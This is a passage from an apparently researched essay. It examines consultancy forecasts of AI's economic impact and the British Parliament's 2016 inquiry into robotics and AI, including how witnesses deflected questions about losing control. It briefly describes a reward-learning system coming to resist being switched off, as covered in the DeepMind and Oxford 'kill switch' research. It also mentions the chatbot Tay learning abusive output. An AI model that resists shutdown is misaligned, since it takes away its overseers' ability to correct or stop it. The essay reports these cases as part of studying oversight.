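Accenture, a consulting and technology company, used some of the same data to reach a much more optimistic conclusion. *Why artificial intelligence is the future of growth* (2016), by Mark Purdy, who ran the company's economic research, and Paul Daugherty, its chief technology officer, presented AI as a cure for slow growth in rich countries. Frontier Economics, a consultancy, says in *The scope and potential economic impact of artificial intelligence* that it provided the modelling.

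Economists usually attribute growth to more capital (such as machines and buildings), more labour, and higher total factor productivity, which is how much an economy produces from a given amount of capital and labour. They normally treat new technology as raising productivity. Purdy and Daugherty added AI as a fourth source of growth, a "capital-labor hybrid" that can do work as people do and, unlike an ordinary machine, improves with use.

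To estimate this, according to their appendix, they adapted a growth model by the economist Robin Hanson, in which either a person or a machine can do each task. They took the share of tasks that machines could do from Frey and Osborne, and assumed that firms would automate half of those tasks by 2035. They then adjusted for each country's ability to absorb new technology, using an index that includes its computer networks, regulation and investment. They also assumed that total employment would stay constant in the long run.

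Accenture's model turned a warning about jobs into a forecast of growth by assuming that people whose work was automated would stay employed. Suppose an economy has 100 workers and machines could do 40% of their tasks. If machines take on half of those tasks, they do the work of 20 people. If those 20 become unemployed, the economy produces about as much as before. If all 100 stay in work and find other useful things to do, the economy has the equivalent of 120 workers. Because the model assumed the second outcome, it could not be used to predict whether AI would cause unemployment.

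Purdy and Daugherty expected US output in 2035 to be $23.8 trillion without AI and $32.1 trillion with it. They also published an intermediate case, in which AI raised total factor productivity as earlier technologies had and added only $0.9 trillion. The other $7.4 trillion, almost nine-tenths of the gain, came from assuming that AI would be a new factor of production. There are reasonable arguments for that assumption, and they look stronger now that AI systems can carry out long pieces of work by themselves.

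Accenture's press release *Artificial Intelligence Poised to Double Annual Economic Growth Rate* (2016) made the claim in its title about 12 developed economies. In its forecast, the growth rate roughly doubled or more than doubled in six of them. It rose from 2.6% to 4.6% in the United States, an increase of about three-quarters, and from 2.5% to 3.9% in Britain. Frontier Economics was more careful and said that the gains required both investment in AI and the institutions, science and flexibility to use it.

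### What "4.6% by 2035" could mean

Accenture said that American growth could rise from 2.6% to 4.6% "by 2035". A listener could take this to mean that the economy grows at 4.6% every year until then, or that it reaches 4.6% only at the end. The difference is large because growth compounds. Over the 19 years from 2016 to 2035, every $100 of output becomes $163 at 2.6% annual growth and $235 at 4.6%.

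The table below applies different growth paths to Accenture's American baseline for 2035. The first four rows are simple calculations, and the last is the total the company published.

| Growth path from 2016 to 2035 | US output in 2035 | Gain over the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| 2.6% every year | $23.8 trillion | None |
| 2.6% until 2034, then 4.6% in 2035 | $24.3 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| A steady rise from 2.6% to 4.6% | $28.9 trillion | $5.1 trillion |
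| 4.6% every year | $34.4 trillion | $10.6 trillion |
| Accenture's published total | $32.1 trillion | $8.3 trillion |

The economy would be 2% larger than otherwise if the higher rate arrives only in the final year, and 44% larger if it holds throughout. These two extreme readings of the sentence differ by about $10 trillion.

Accenture's total is close to the top of this range. To reach it without ever growing faster than 4.6%, the economy would have to grow at that rate for about 15 and a half of the 19 years, starting around 2019. Purdy and Daugherty compared 2035 without AI to 2035 after the economy had fully absorbed it, but did not describe such a path. They chose a distant year because new technology takes time to have an effect. From 2017 to 2025, annual American growth exceeded 4.6% only in 2021, during the recovery from the pandemic. Very fast growth in the 2030s is still possible,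 but reaching the $8.3 trillion now requires growth well above the headline rate. A legislator who heard "double the growth rate" could not have known this without asking for the yearly figures.

### PwC's $15.7 trillion

The accounting and consulting firm PwC published its estimate in *Sizing the prize* in June 2017 and explained the method in *The macroeconomic impact of artificial intelligence* (2018). PwC expected the world economy to grow from about $75 trillion in 2016 to $114 trillion in 2030 without further advances from AI. With those advances, the 2030 economy could be up to 14%, or $15.7 trillion, larger.

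PwC treated productivity and consumption separately. For productivity, its economists looked at how output per worker had varied with investment in technology. No country had a long series of data on AI, so they used broader categories of equipment that included AI and assumed AI would behave like the rest. They used one country to represent each region, such as Argentina for Latin America. They combined the results with an earlier PwC study of how many jobs machines could take over.

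To estimate AI's effect on consumption, PwC's staff and the German research organisation Fraunhofer collected nearly 300 possible uses of AI. According to PwC's *Economic impact of AI by 2030*, they scored each use from 1 to 5 on criteria such as whether AI would improve a product's quality, tailor it to the buyer or save the buyer time. The economists then converted the scores into amounts that consumers might be willing to pay.

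Both sets of numbers went into a computable general equilibrium model, a large set of equations describing how households, firms and governments in different regions trade. In the model, better products raise demand and profits, profits attract new firms, competition lowers prices, and lower prices let people buy more. Most of the gain on the consumption side came from the entry of new firms, not from people's first reaction to better products. AI adoption followed an S-shaped curve, slow at first, then fast, then slow again.

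The study forecast that consumption would account for $9.1 trillion of the gain in 2030, or 58%, and productivity for the other $6.6 trillion. But over the whole period from 2017 to 2030, productivity would account for about 55% of the gain, because the model's productivity gains arrive sooner. A speaker could therefore use the same study to present AI mainly as a way to make workers more efficient or mainly as a source of better products.

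PwC also tested some of its assumptions. If the world took ten more years to adopt AI, the gain in 2030 fell to $11.2 trillion. If adoption started later and then sped up, it was $14.2 trillion, and if consumers cared less about quality, it was $15.2 trillion. None of these tests changed the most doubtful step, which was to infer AI's effect on productivity from older technology. The forecast could also be too low, because PwC assumed no adoption at all in India and other countries for which it lacked data, and left out any kind of AI that nobody had conceived of by 2017.

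PwC described the result as the potential "size of the economic prize", with wars, financial crises and everything else held constant, and told readers not to treat it as a growth forecast. Its baseline already included the average pace of past technological progress, and PwC acknowledged that it was hard to tell how much of AI's contribution would come on top of that. The estimate will be difficult to check even in 2030, because nobody will be able to observe the world economy without AI.

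Even a member with little interest in productivity models could also see the regional results as a race between two countries. China stood to gain 26.1% and North America 14.5%, and together they accounted for nearly 70% of the total.

In 2025 PwC returned to the subject with *Value in motion*, which replaced the single headline case with scenarios. PwC staff and outside experts described possible futures in workshops, then chose the high, medium or low value from published research that best fitted each one. The scenarios show the uncertainty better than one number does, although the people in the workshops still decided how wide the range was.

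### McKinsey's $13 trillion

In September 2018 the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, published *Notes from the AI frontier*, a simulation of how companies would adopt AI and how this would affect the world economy. According to a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin, also titled *Notes from the AI frontier* (2018), the main result was about $13 trillion of additional output by 2030, or 1.2% a year, after subtracting transition costs and the effects of competition between firms.

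McKinsey's forecast is close to PwC's, though its figure looks smaller. PwC's 14% gain, spread over the 13 years to 2030, is about 1% a year, slightly less than McKinsey's 1.2%. The dollar totals differ partly because the firms compared their AI scenarios with different baselines.

The result depended heavily on how fast companies would take up AI. In the model, about 70% of companies used at least one kind of AI by 2030, Netimperative reported. In a version of the study for the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, Bughin and Seong (2018) wrote that adoption might be "at the high end" of what earlier technologies had achieved. They also listed reasons it might be slower, including that late adopters could find it hard to get any benefit.

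The study gave McKinsey's customers a strong reason to adopt AI quickly. Companies that fully absorbed AI within five to seven years might double their cash flow, while those that did not might lose about 20%. Lewis Silkin also noted the study's warning that AI could widen gaps between countries and between workers. The study therefore gave legislators reason to act quickly and to worry about inequality.

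McKinsey's assumption about adoption now looks reasonable. *Firm Data on AI* (2026), by Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that around 70% of their firms already used AI. The comparison is loose because the survey covered four rich countries and McKinsey was modelling the whole world. More than 80% of the firms also reported that AI had not affected their employment or productivity over the previous three years, so firms can evidently adopt AI before it makes them more productive.

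### Who paid, and which harms the models counted

Three of the five studies came from firms that sell advice on using AI.

| Study | Who paid or hosted | What the organisation sold | Harms in the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne | Oxford University hosted the workshop; the paper names no commercial sponsor | No consulting services | Exposure of jobs to automation |
| Arntz and colleagues | The OECD commissioned and funded it | Nothing commercial; it advises governments | Exposure of jobs to automation |
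| Purdy and Daugherty | Accenture | Consulting and technology services | None, since employment stayed constant |
| PwC | PwC | Accounting and consulting | Displaced workers |
| McKinsey Global Institute | McKinsey's partners | Management consulting | Transition costs and losses to workers |

The consulting firms were open about their commercial interest. PwC wrote that it was already using the research to help clients stand out from their competitors. Accenture (2017) followed its growth forecast with a forecast that AI could raise company profits by an average of 38% by 2035. A firm in this position has little reason to publish a low estimate, since a high one attracts attention and the firm loses nothing if the gains fail to appear.

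Company funding did not always produce a large estimate. Facebook funded a 2016 study by the consultancy Analysis Group, which PwC summarised. The study put AI's global economic effect at between $1.49 trillion and $2.95 trillion over ten years, much less than 1% of the world economy a year. Perhaps few people remember it because the estimate was so modest. Legislators were more likely to hear striking figures.

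None of the five models included accidents, deliberate misuse or loss of control. PwC's diagram of what affects adoption came closest, since it included consumer trust and regulation. A serious accident could in principle enter the model through those factors, but only by slowing sales.

The forecasters had heard of the risk of losing control of AI. Purdy and Daugherty quoted Elon Musk's warning that AI could be humanity's "biggest existential threat" alongside a more hopeful view from the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and wrote that the outcome would depend on how people managed the transition. They recommended a code of ethics and help for displaced workers. Frey and Osborne thanked four researchers on the long-term risks of AI for their suggestions: Nick Bostrom, Stuart Armstrong, Daniel Dewey and Anders Sandberg. Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, the best-known argument about losing control of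 AI, came out the following year. It came from the same university as Frey and Osborne's paper, the best-known estimate of jobs at risk, and the groups behind the two overlapped.

It was reasonable for economists to leave out the risk of losing control of AI. Suppose there were a 1% chance that an AI accident would destroy a tenth of world output by 2030. Using PwC's baseline of $114 trillion, the expected loss is about $0.1 trillion, which is small next to a gain of $15.7 trillion. For an accident that killed most people, lost output would be an absurd way to measure the harm. A growth model is therefore a poor tool for assessing this risk, and the omission is no evidence that the risk is small. But the omission becomes a problem when such a model is the only quantitative evidence legislators have. A member could ask how many jobs or trillions of dollars were at stake and get a precise answer,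 while nobody could offer a comparable number for loss of control.

The way these forecasts were made supports a weaker version of the claim that early informants drew legislators' attention away from the risk of losing control of AI. The forecasts made jobs and growth easier to discuss, and commercial firms paid for the most optimistic ones. But the figure that did the most to focus attention on jobs came from academics who had no product to sell and had taken advice from people worried about losing control of AI.

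### Acemoglu's low estimate

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, reached a far smaller number with a much simpler method in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI would affect by the average saving on each. About 20% of American tasks, weighted by the wages paid for them, were exposed to AI. Companies would find it worthwhile to use AI for about 23% of those within ten years, which left 4.6% of all tasks. Experiments suggested that AI would cut labour costs on these tasks by about 27%. Labour is only part of the cost of production, so the total cost of these tasks would fall by about 14%.

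Multiplying 4.6% by 14.4% gives a rise in total factor productivity of about 0.66% over ten years, or less than 0.07% a year. Acemoglu then lowered this to 0.53%, because the experiments had tested tasks that were easy for AI to learn. After allowing for extra investment, total output would be roughly 1% higher after a decade, whereas McKinsey had expected AI to add more than that every year.

The advantage of this method is that anyone can see where the answer comes from and change the inputs. If AI could help with 50% of tasks, companies found it worthwhile for 80% of those, and it cut total costs by 30%, the same multiplication would give 12%, eighteen times Acemoglu's answer. The economists Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the formula in 2024 with other published values and got a middle estimate of 0.68 percentage points a year, about ten times his. Acemoglu's inputs came from studies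 of the chatbots and image recognition systems of the early 2020s, and both the range of tasks AI can do and the savings on them have grown since then.

Acemoglu also left out the possibility that AI would speed up science, because he thought this was unlikely to have large economic effects within ten years. That was reasonable in early 2024, but it is much harder to defend now that AI systems are producing new results in mathematics and doing part of the work of AI research. Even so, a new theorem may take many years to raise productivity.

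Unlike the consultancies, Acemoglu accounted for some misuse of AI. His paper discusses new tasks with negative social value, such as designing software to manipulate people online. These tasks can raise measured output while making people worse off, so he showed how to subtract the harm. His calculation covers harmful things that companies do on purpose, but not systems that their makers cannot correct.

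### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

The first large measurements seemed to support the low estimates. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their pay and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots could affect, including accounting, teaching and software development. Chatbot users reported saving about 3% of their working time on average. Humlum and Vestergaard found no significant effect on earnings or hours in any occupation.

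METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial in early 2025 with 16 experienced software developers working on projects they knew well. For each of 246 tasks, METR randomly decided whether the developer could use AI. The developers expected AI to make them 24% faster and afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster, but they took 19% longer when they could use it. The trial was small and the setting unusual, but the result is a good reason to be careful with surveys in which people estimate their own time savings.

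Neither result is strong evidence about AI in late 2026. The Danish surveys took place in 2023 and 2024, when most users asked a chatbot a question and copied the answer. Developers in the METR trial used tools from early 2025, before AI systems could reliably complete long programming tasks without help. In February 2026 METR reported that developers were probably working faster with newer tools, but that it could no longer measure the gain properly. Many developers did not want to take part if they might have to do some tasks without AI, and those who dropped out were likely to be the ones AI helped most.

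The executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed also expected the effects to grow. On average, they thought AI would raise their firms' productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years. This productivity gain is well above Acemoglu's path and well below Accenture's, but the executives may have been thinking of the AI they already had. Companies took decades to reorganise factories around electric motors, and for much of that time the gains hardly appeared in national statistics. Low figures from the first three years of widespread chatbot use are therefore compatible with either a small or a very large effect in 2035.

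## The British Parliament, 2016 to 2018

In 2016, the British Parliament received a new estimate, based on Frey and Osborne's method, that 35% of British jobs were at high risk of automation. The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee was then holding the first of two parliamentary inquiries into AI. It took evidence that spring and summer, and its members asked about control risk from the first question onward. A House of Lords committee gathered much more evidence in 2017 and 2018, chose to write about narrow AI, and called the real risks "mundane".

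### How the Commons inquiry began

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee asked the government for a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy. The government could not produce one, so the committee opened an inquiry, according to the committee's report, *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016).

In March 2016 the committee called for written evidence on four subjects, starting with jobs and skills. The others were whether Britain was exploiting the economic and social opportunities, research funding, and lastly "social, legal and ethical issues". Anyone who wanted to write about control risk had to do so under the last heading. As in Washington in 1955, members had put jobs on the agenda before any witness spoke, though this time they left room for other concerns.

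The committee received 67 submissions and questioned 12 witnesses over two days. Five of the witnesses were academics and three worked for public bodies that fund or carry out research. Three came from companies: Microsoft, the consultancy Deloitte, and the robot maker ABB. The last worked for Article 36, a group that campaigns on weapons. Nobody came from a trade union. The mix of witnesses was much like that in the exploratory hearings that Ban and colleagues counted in Congress.

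### The first panel, 24 May 2016

Four scientists and research managers went first. Rob Buckingham ran the robotics centre of the UK Atomic Energy Authority. Stephen Muggleton spoke for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Nick Jennings spoke for a working group at the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. Philip Nelson chaired Research Councils UK, which brought together the main public funders of research.

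The chair, Nicola Blackwood, began by telling the panel that Elon Musk had compared developing AI to "summoning the demon", while others thought general AI was decades away (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2016). Jennings answered that narrow AI was already in phones and on Facebook, and that general AI was "an extremely long way away". Blackwood then asked whether machines would replace people or make them more productive.

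Jim Dowd, a Labour MP, asked whether the public feared that autonomous systems were becoming something "we may not be able to control". Nelson said such fears were understandable. He said driverless cars on trial in California had fewer accidents than ordinary cars, and argued that people could put their fears aside if engineers properly verified the technology (checked that it met its specification) and validated it (checked that the specification was the right one). Dowd replied that there had to be a firmer basis than a mediocre driver being better than a bad one.

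He then asked how anyone could be sure that a system that learns and adapts was learning what its makers intended. Muggleton said engineers needed a way to find exactly where a learning system had failed, so that they could retrain it. Dowd pointed out that even ordinary software is rarely free of faults. Jennings answered that for software that doesn't change, researchers could now prove that it would do some things and not others, if somebody paid for the work. For software that keeps changing, he said, "we do not really know how to do" this in general. Nelson agreed and called it a fundamental problem in science.

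These were good answers, but they undermined Nelson's first one. He had told Dowd that verification would deal with people's fears. A few minutes later, he and Jennings said nobody knew how to verify the systems Dowd was asking about, and no member pointed out the conflict.

Graham Stringer, also Labour, apologised before asking "the 'Terminator' question", whether AI could get out of control as it does in the film, where a weapons system becomes self-aware and turns on people. Buckingham said that if the committee pursued this too far it would miss what mattered, "the impact now on jobs and growth". Jennings said that the problem would not trouble anyone in the room in their lifetime. Stringer asked whether it might happen in the more distant future, and Nelson said only that the future was hard to predict. When Stringer observed that Nelson was not ruling it out, Nelson said that good regulation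 would prevent such scenarios.

Buckingham's reply is as clear a case as any in the British transcripts of a witness turning a question about control into one about jobs. He worked for a public research body, and he and Nelson wanted public money. Nelson told the committee that a national programme of robotics centres would cost "hundreds of millions" of pounds, and Buckingham called that sum peanuts. People asking Parliament for this kind of investment had an obvious reason to prefer talking about growth to talking about danger. They may also have believed what they said, since most computer scientists at the time would have agreed that general AI was far off.

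The answers members got also depended on how they phrased the question. Dowd asked about learning systems that drift from their makers' intentions, a concern that doesn't assume self-awareness or a particular date, and the panel told him about an unsolved research problem. Stringer asked about a film and got reassurance. When Matt Warman, a Conservative, took over the questioning, he began "Setting aside the Skynet problem" (Skynet is the film's weapons system) and moved to job losses. Warman said he wanted people to support AI and that its supporters most needed to win the argument about jobs.

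At the end, Dowd tried once more, asking whether engineers could build in something like the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, with a ban on harming people that overrides every other instruction. Buckingham pointed out that Asimov's stories are about how the laws break down. Nelson mentioned a set of principles published by one of the research councils but could not recite them. Blackwood thanked the panel and drew everyone back "from the apocalyptic abyss".

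### Owen Cotton-Barratt and Richard Moyes

The committee then heard from Owen Cotton-Barratt of the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford research group that Nick Bostrom directed. Blackwood repeated her opening question and this time received numerical estimates. Cotton-Barratt said that in several surveys the average AI researcher saw an even chance of human-level AI by some date between 2040 and 2050, and perhaps a 10% chance in the 2020s. He acknowledged that people who choose to work on AI may be optimists, but thought their judgement was better than an outsider's.

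Within about an hour, the committee heard Jennings say that nobody present would live to see machines out of control, and Cotton-Barratt say that experts gave a one-in-ten chance that machines as capable as people would be possible within fourteen years. These statements are about different things and don't strictly contradict each other, but they would give a legislator very different ideas of how urgent the issue was. AI has since advanced much faster than the first panel expected, and the surveys now look like the better guide.

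Cotton-Barratt explained control risk without referring to films. He said people still need AI systems to act in line with human interests, even when the systems are too powerful for people to understand and monitor everything they do. Reasonable people disagreed about whether systems that do this would be easy or hard to build, he said, and the government should not assume that it would be easy. Chris Green, a Conservative member, brought up the term researchers use for this problem, "value alignment", and asked how anyone would design it.

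Blackwood asked whether it was too early to work on checking such systems, or whether too few people were doing so. Cotton-Barratt said it was mostly that too few people were. With most technologies, he said, it would be too early, because research gets easier once there is something to test. He considered AI an exception because its effects could be so large that people ought to prepare in advance.

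Cotton-Barratt's advice to Parliament would have given a member who wanted to act on control risk a case for research grants but little to put in a bill. He said it was too early for a definite answer to the long-term questions and that legislators "should not be trying to create one". He advised them to write rules for present systems that would still make sense if the systems became far more capable, to keep a person involved in any important enough decision, and to fund research. When Warman asked whether AI needed its own ethics council, Cotton-Barratt thought the data ethics council the government was already planning would probably be enough for now.

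He also had to share the session with Richard Moyes of Article 36, who said at once that his expertise was in weapons, not general AI. The Ministry of Defence had promised that British weapons would always be under "human control", and Moyes wanted it to define the phrase. A commander who picks one object for a weapon to hit clearly controls the attack. A commander who picks a type of object in a small area has less control, and one who sends a weapon to search a wide area for many hours can hardly predict where it will strike. Moyes wanted an international rule about where on this scale control stops being meaningful.

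Human control of weapons and the risk of losing control of AI systems are overlapping concerns, but they need different remedies. Moyes worried that people would hand over decisions they could have kept, which a treaty could forbid. Cotton-Barratt worried that systems might not do what people wanted even when everyone intended to stay in charge.

### What the risk researchers sent in writing

Cotton-Barratt's institute had also submitted written evidence jointly with the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, the Global Priorities Project and the Future of Life Institute. All four organisations work on dangers that could kill very large numbers of people or end civilisation. According to the committee's report, they argued that Britain could best use its expertise through a "Warnock-Style" commission. Mary Warnock, a philosopher, had led an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro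 fertilisation in the early 1980s, and Parliament later set up a regulator for the field. Jennings had praised the same model in the oral evidence and contrasted it with genetically modified crops, where he thought scientists had talked to the public too late.

Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk with the astronomer Martin Rees and the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, wrote *The Future of Artificial Intelligence* in a personal capacity. The paper started from economic value. In 1965 the mathematician I. J. Good, who had worked on wartime codebreaking with Alan Turing, tried to estimate what a machine cleverer than any person would be worth. Good took an existing estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth £100 billion to the economy, and guessed that the machine might be worth a million times as much. But he added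 that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the effect would be huge but might be negative.

Price wrote that every step toward such a machine would be worth a great deal of money, so companies would keep taking steps without anyone deciding where they should lead. This argument tied the risk of losing control to economic growth, so a higher growth forecast from a consultancy makes it stronger.

Price did not claim to know when general AI would arrive, and he thought a single government intervention would be useless. He asked for a permanent body under the government's chief scientific adviser to monitor the long-term future of AI. He wanted its terms to make long-term issues its explicit purpose, because otherwise short-term concerns would always take priority.

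People from these institutes had good access to the committee. They accounted for five of the 65 entries in its list of written evidence and one of its 12 witnesses. The five entries were Price's paper, the joint submission, a submission from Simon Beard of the Cambridge centre, one from the Global Priorities Project alone, and a later note from Cotton-Barratt.

### Deloitte, Michael Osborne and Microsoft, 28 June 2016

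The second day was mostly about jobs. Blackwood again asked how close general-purpose machines were, and all four panel members played the prospect down or changed the subject. Michael Osborne, who was well known for his estimates of jobs at risk, called general AI "a very distant prospect" in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016). He thought recent progress had come mainly from applying existing methods to narrow tasks with plenty of data. Angus Knowles-Cutler, who ran Deloitte's London office, warned that interest in advanced AI could distract members from the automation already happening in ordinary workplaces.

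Knowles-Cutler reported that Deloitte had studied 360 types of job and concluded that technology had destroyed about 800,000 British jobs in 15 years and directly or indirectly created 3.5 million. The new jobs paid £10,000 a year more on average. Deloitte's work with Frey and Osborne suggested that machines could take over about 35% of existing jobs within 10 to 20 years, and that jobs paying £30,000 or less were five times as vulnerable as those paying £100,000 or more. He cautioned that the 35% covered only what was technically possible and ignored cost and public resistance.

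This estimate reached the committee by several routes. Deloitte had published it, and Knowles-Cutler presented it with Osborne sitting beside him. The Oxford Martin School (2016), which housed Osborne's programme on employment at Oxford, reported that Frey and Osborne's research had also gone to the committee as evidence. The Bank of England had used similar research to suggest that up to 15 million British jobs could be at risk. Most of this work relied on the same method, but a member could easily have taken it for wide agreement.

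Stringer was sceptical about the growth figures as well as about control. He asked why, if technology had done so much, national productivity figures did not show it. Knowles-Cutler gave an answer that did not satisfy him, then invited the rest of the panel to try, but a bell called members away to vote. After the break, Knowles-Cutler suggested that industries such as car making and retail had adopted new technology and become more productive, while business and financial services had not yet done so. On the first day, Nelson had admitted having no answer to the same question about computers in general.

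Osborne took control more seriously than his first answer suggested. Tania Mathias, a Conservative, asked how anyone could verify that a system that learns was still doing what its makers intended, and called this "the Hollywood question". "I do not think it is a Hollywood question," Osborne replied. He said it was critical to his field, and that researchers had neglected it while they competed for slightly better scores on well-defined tasks. He believed they would solve it, but he criticised deep learning because its results were harder to verify. Deep learning was behind most of AI's recent successes at the time, and most of the leading AI systems built since then use it.

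Mathias then asked whether anyone could build AI that shared human values. Osborne said the difficulty was knowing what human values are. Machine learning had advanced by picking tasks with clear right and wrong answers, he said, and it was much harder to imagine an algorithm that understood everything a person wants. This is close to Bostrom's argument that people cannot specify their values exactly. Mathias joked that nobody could have "Tibetan AI", and Blackwood closed the session after a brief exchange.

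Dave Coplin, Microsoft's chief envisioning officer, objected to the committee's line of questioning. He said the conversation should be about how technology helps people achieve more, not about humans versus machines. Starting there, he told members, "we move very quickly away from the regulation of robots and AI" to the supply of skills. No other company witness in this inquiry tried so plainly to change how members approached the subject. He was steering them away from job losses as much as from control.

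Dowd questioned Coplin about Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that had learned from the public to produce abusive messages. Microsoft had withdrawn it after 16 hours. Coplin explained that Tay had worked roughly as designed, since it learned by repetition and people had trained it to repeat terrible things. Dowd asked whether none of Microsoft's very clever staff had seen this coming. Coplin said that computer scientists absorbed in a new machine do not think about people who want to pervert it, and that next time he would add filters. Tay was a small, harmless-looking system that Microsoft stopped easily, but it had shown members that a machine could learn something its makers had not intended.

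Coplin did call for some regulation. He wanted companies to be accountable for their algorithms, and asked for help with privacy, bias and machines that kill. Blackwood asked what progress Microsoft had made in verifying systems that keep learning, and Coplin said he did not know the area well. When Mike Wilson of ABB was asked how to prevent unwanted behaviour, he said that factory robots did not make their own decisions. Neither company had sent anyone who could answer the committee's main technical question about control.

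### What the Commons report kept

Three members visited Google DeepMind in London on 6 June, between the two sessions, and met two of its founders, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman. A note at the back of the committee's report lists safety among the subjects they discussed, including "safe exploration", which means letting a system learn by trying new actions but not dangerous ones. DeepMind sent written evidence but gave no oral evidence, so there is no transcript of what its founders told the MPs.

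The committee published its report on 12 October 2016. It has 99 numbered paragraphs.

| Subject | Paragraphs |
|---|---|
| Introduction | 11 |
| Jobs, productivity and skills | 26 |
| Verifying that systems work as intended | 4 |
| Other ethical and legal issues, and who should oversee them | 33 |
| Research, funding and the robotics industry | 25 |

The longest chapter is about ethics, despite the attention to jobs. But most of that chapter is about transparency, bias, privacy, driverless cars and weapons.

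The four paragraphs on verification are accurate and quite frank. The committee repeated Osborne's view that researchers were not where they would want to be, and quoted others who said that no clear method existed for verifying systems whose behaviour changes over time. It also mentioned two pieces of research from that June. In one, researchers from DeepMind and Oxford worked on what the BBC called a "kill switch". A system that learns from rewards may come to avoid being switched off because it earns less whenever someone stops it, so they looked for ways to interrupt such a system repeatedly without teaching it to resist. The other was a paper on practical safety problems by researchers from Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley. The committee's clerks had therefore found and understood research directly on control risk that was only about three months old when members agreed the report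 in September.

The report conveyed the broader argument less well. Its introduction quotes a warning from Stephen Hawking and others that dismissing highly intelligent machines as science fiction could be "our worst mistake ever", but the committee did not take this further. It wrote that people disagreed about when general AI might arrive and whether it was possible, but left out the surveys Cotton-Barratt had described and his point that making machines share human aims might be hard. A footnote cites Price in support of the statement that nobody had yet built general AI, which was not why he wrote. The committee also cited the Global Priorities Project, one of the four risk groups, as an authority for the hopeful view that new jobs would replace those lost to machines.

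The committee reported no consensus on jobs. It repeated Knowles-Cutler's warning about what the 35% figure left out, and Osborne's fear that new jobs might pay less. It was less careful with other figures. It cited an estimate from Barclays, which has manufacturers among its customers, that investing £1.24 billion in automation could add £60.5 billion to manufacturing over ten years, a return of nearly fifty to one. It also quoted McKinsey's statement that society was changing ten times faster than in the Industrial Revolution and at 300 times the scale, with "roughly 3,000 times the impact". The last figure is the product of the other two, which is not a meaningful measure of impact, but the committee included it without comment.

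Its recommendations on jobs focused on skills. It urged the government to publish its overdue digital strategy and make education flexible enough for people to retrain throughout their lives. It also called for the government to set up the leadership council for robotics that ministers had promised in 2015 and that Nelson and Buckingham had asked for.

The committee's main recommendation on ethics was a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence at the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for data science. The commission would set principles for AI and advise the government on any regulation needed to put "limits to its progression". The existential-risk institutes, the innovation charity Nesta and the campaign group Future Advocacy had all asked for a commission. The committee therefore recommended much of what the risk researchers wanted, and went further than Cotton-Barratt had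 suggested when Warman asked him about an ethics council. It did not adopt Price's condition that the new body be explicitly for long-term questions.

Some of the members most interested in control had no part in the final vote. Blackwood had left the chair in July. Only five members were present to agree the report on 13 September, and Dowd and Stringer were not among them. Their absence may not have changed much, since members can comment on drafts beforehand, and Green and Mathias, who had both asked about human values, were present. The minutes record no amendments.

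Mathias, by then acting chair, presented the report to the press. She said that AI had "some way to go" before it resembled the robots in *Star Wars*, although science fiction was slowly becoming fact, and that it was too soon for rules covering the whole sector (UKTN, 2016). Osborne gave evidence to the same committee again in January 2023, when Stringer and Carol Monaghan were still members (House of Commons Science and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023).

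### The government's reply

The Turing Institute wrote to the committee about the proposed commission nine days after the report came out, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry* page. The government took three months to reply. Parliament's catalogue dates the reply to 16 January 2017 and lists it as *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2017), under the committee's present name, the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee.

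The next day Ottoline Leyser and Genevra Richardson, two academics leading a joint Royal Society and British Academy project on data governance, welcomed the reply. The Royal Society (2017) quoted them as pleased that ministers would draw on expertise to find the best principles and "the soundest regulation" for AI. They also described data-driven technology in phones, smart meters and toys, and its benefits for medical diagnosis. Within eight months, the discussion Blackwood had opened with Musk's demon had moved on to the governance of household data, a real problem that experts were ready to work on. The government was already planning a council on data ethics.

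The commission at the Turing Institute was never set up. In November 2017 ministers announced a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, whose name shows which of the committee's concerns the government had taken up.

### The All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI

Members who wanted to learn about AI without holding an inquiry could join the All-Party Parliamentary Group on Artificial Intelligence, which began work in January 2017. Such groups are informal bodies run by MPs and peers. They have no power to summon witnesses or propose laws, and outside organisations often pay for their staff. Stephen Metcalfe, a Conservative MP who had recently become chair of the Science and Technology Committee, led this one with Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. A think tank called the Big Innovation Centre served as the secretariat, organising the meetings and writing up the results. Companies including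 Deloitte, Microsoft and PwC have supplied much of the money.

Deloitte and Microsoft had been witnesses in the Commons inquiry, and PwC would soon publish its $15.7 trillion forecast. All three had services to sell to organisations adopting AI. Paying for a group's meetings is an example of the help that Hall and Deardorff described, and it also gives the secretariat a say in who speaks.

Despite its corporate funding, the group also discussed control risk. On 19 July 2017 it met jointly with the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations to discuss "How do we make AI safe for humans?" Martin Rees, who sits in the Lords as Lord Rees of Ludlow, chaired the meeting. The APPG for Future Generations' *Long Term Artificial Intelligence Risks* lists the speakers as Bostrom, Shahar Avin of the Cambridge risk centre, the computer scientist Joanna Bryson and Edward Felten, a former deputy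 chief technology officer at the White House. Parliamentarians who came that evening could question Bostrom, who wrote *Superintelligence*, in person several months before the Lords committee wrote its report.

### The Lords committee and narrow AI

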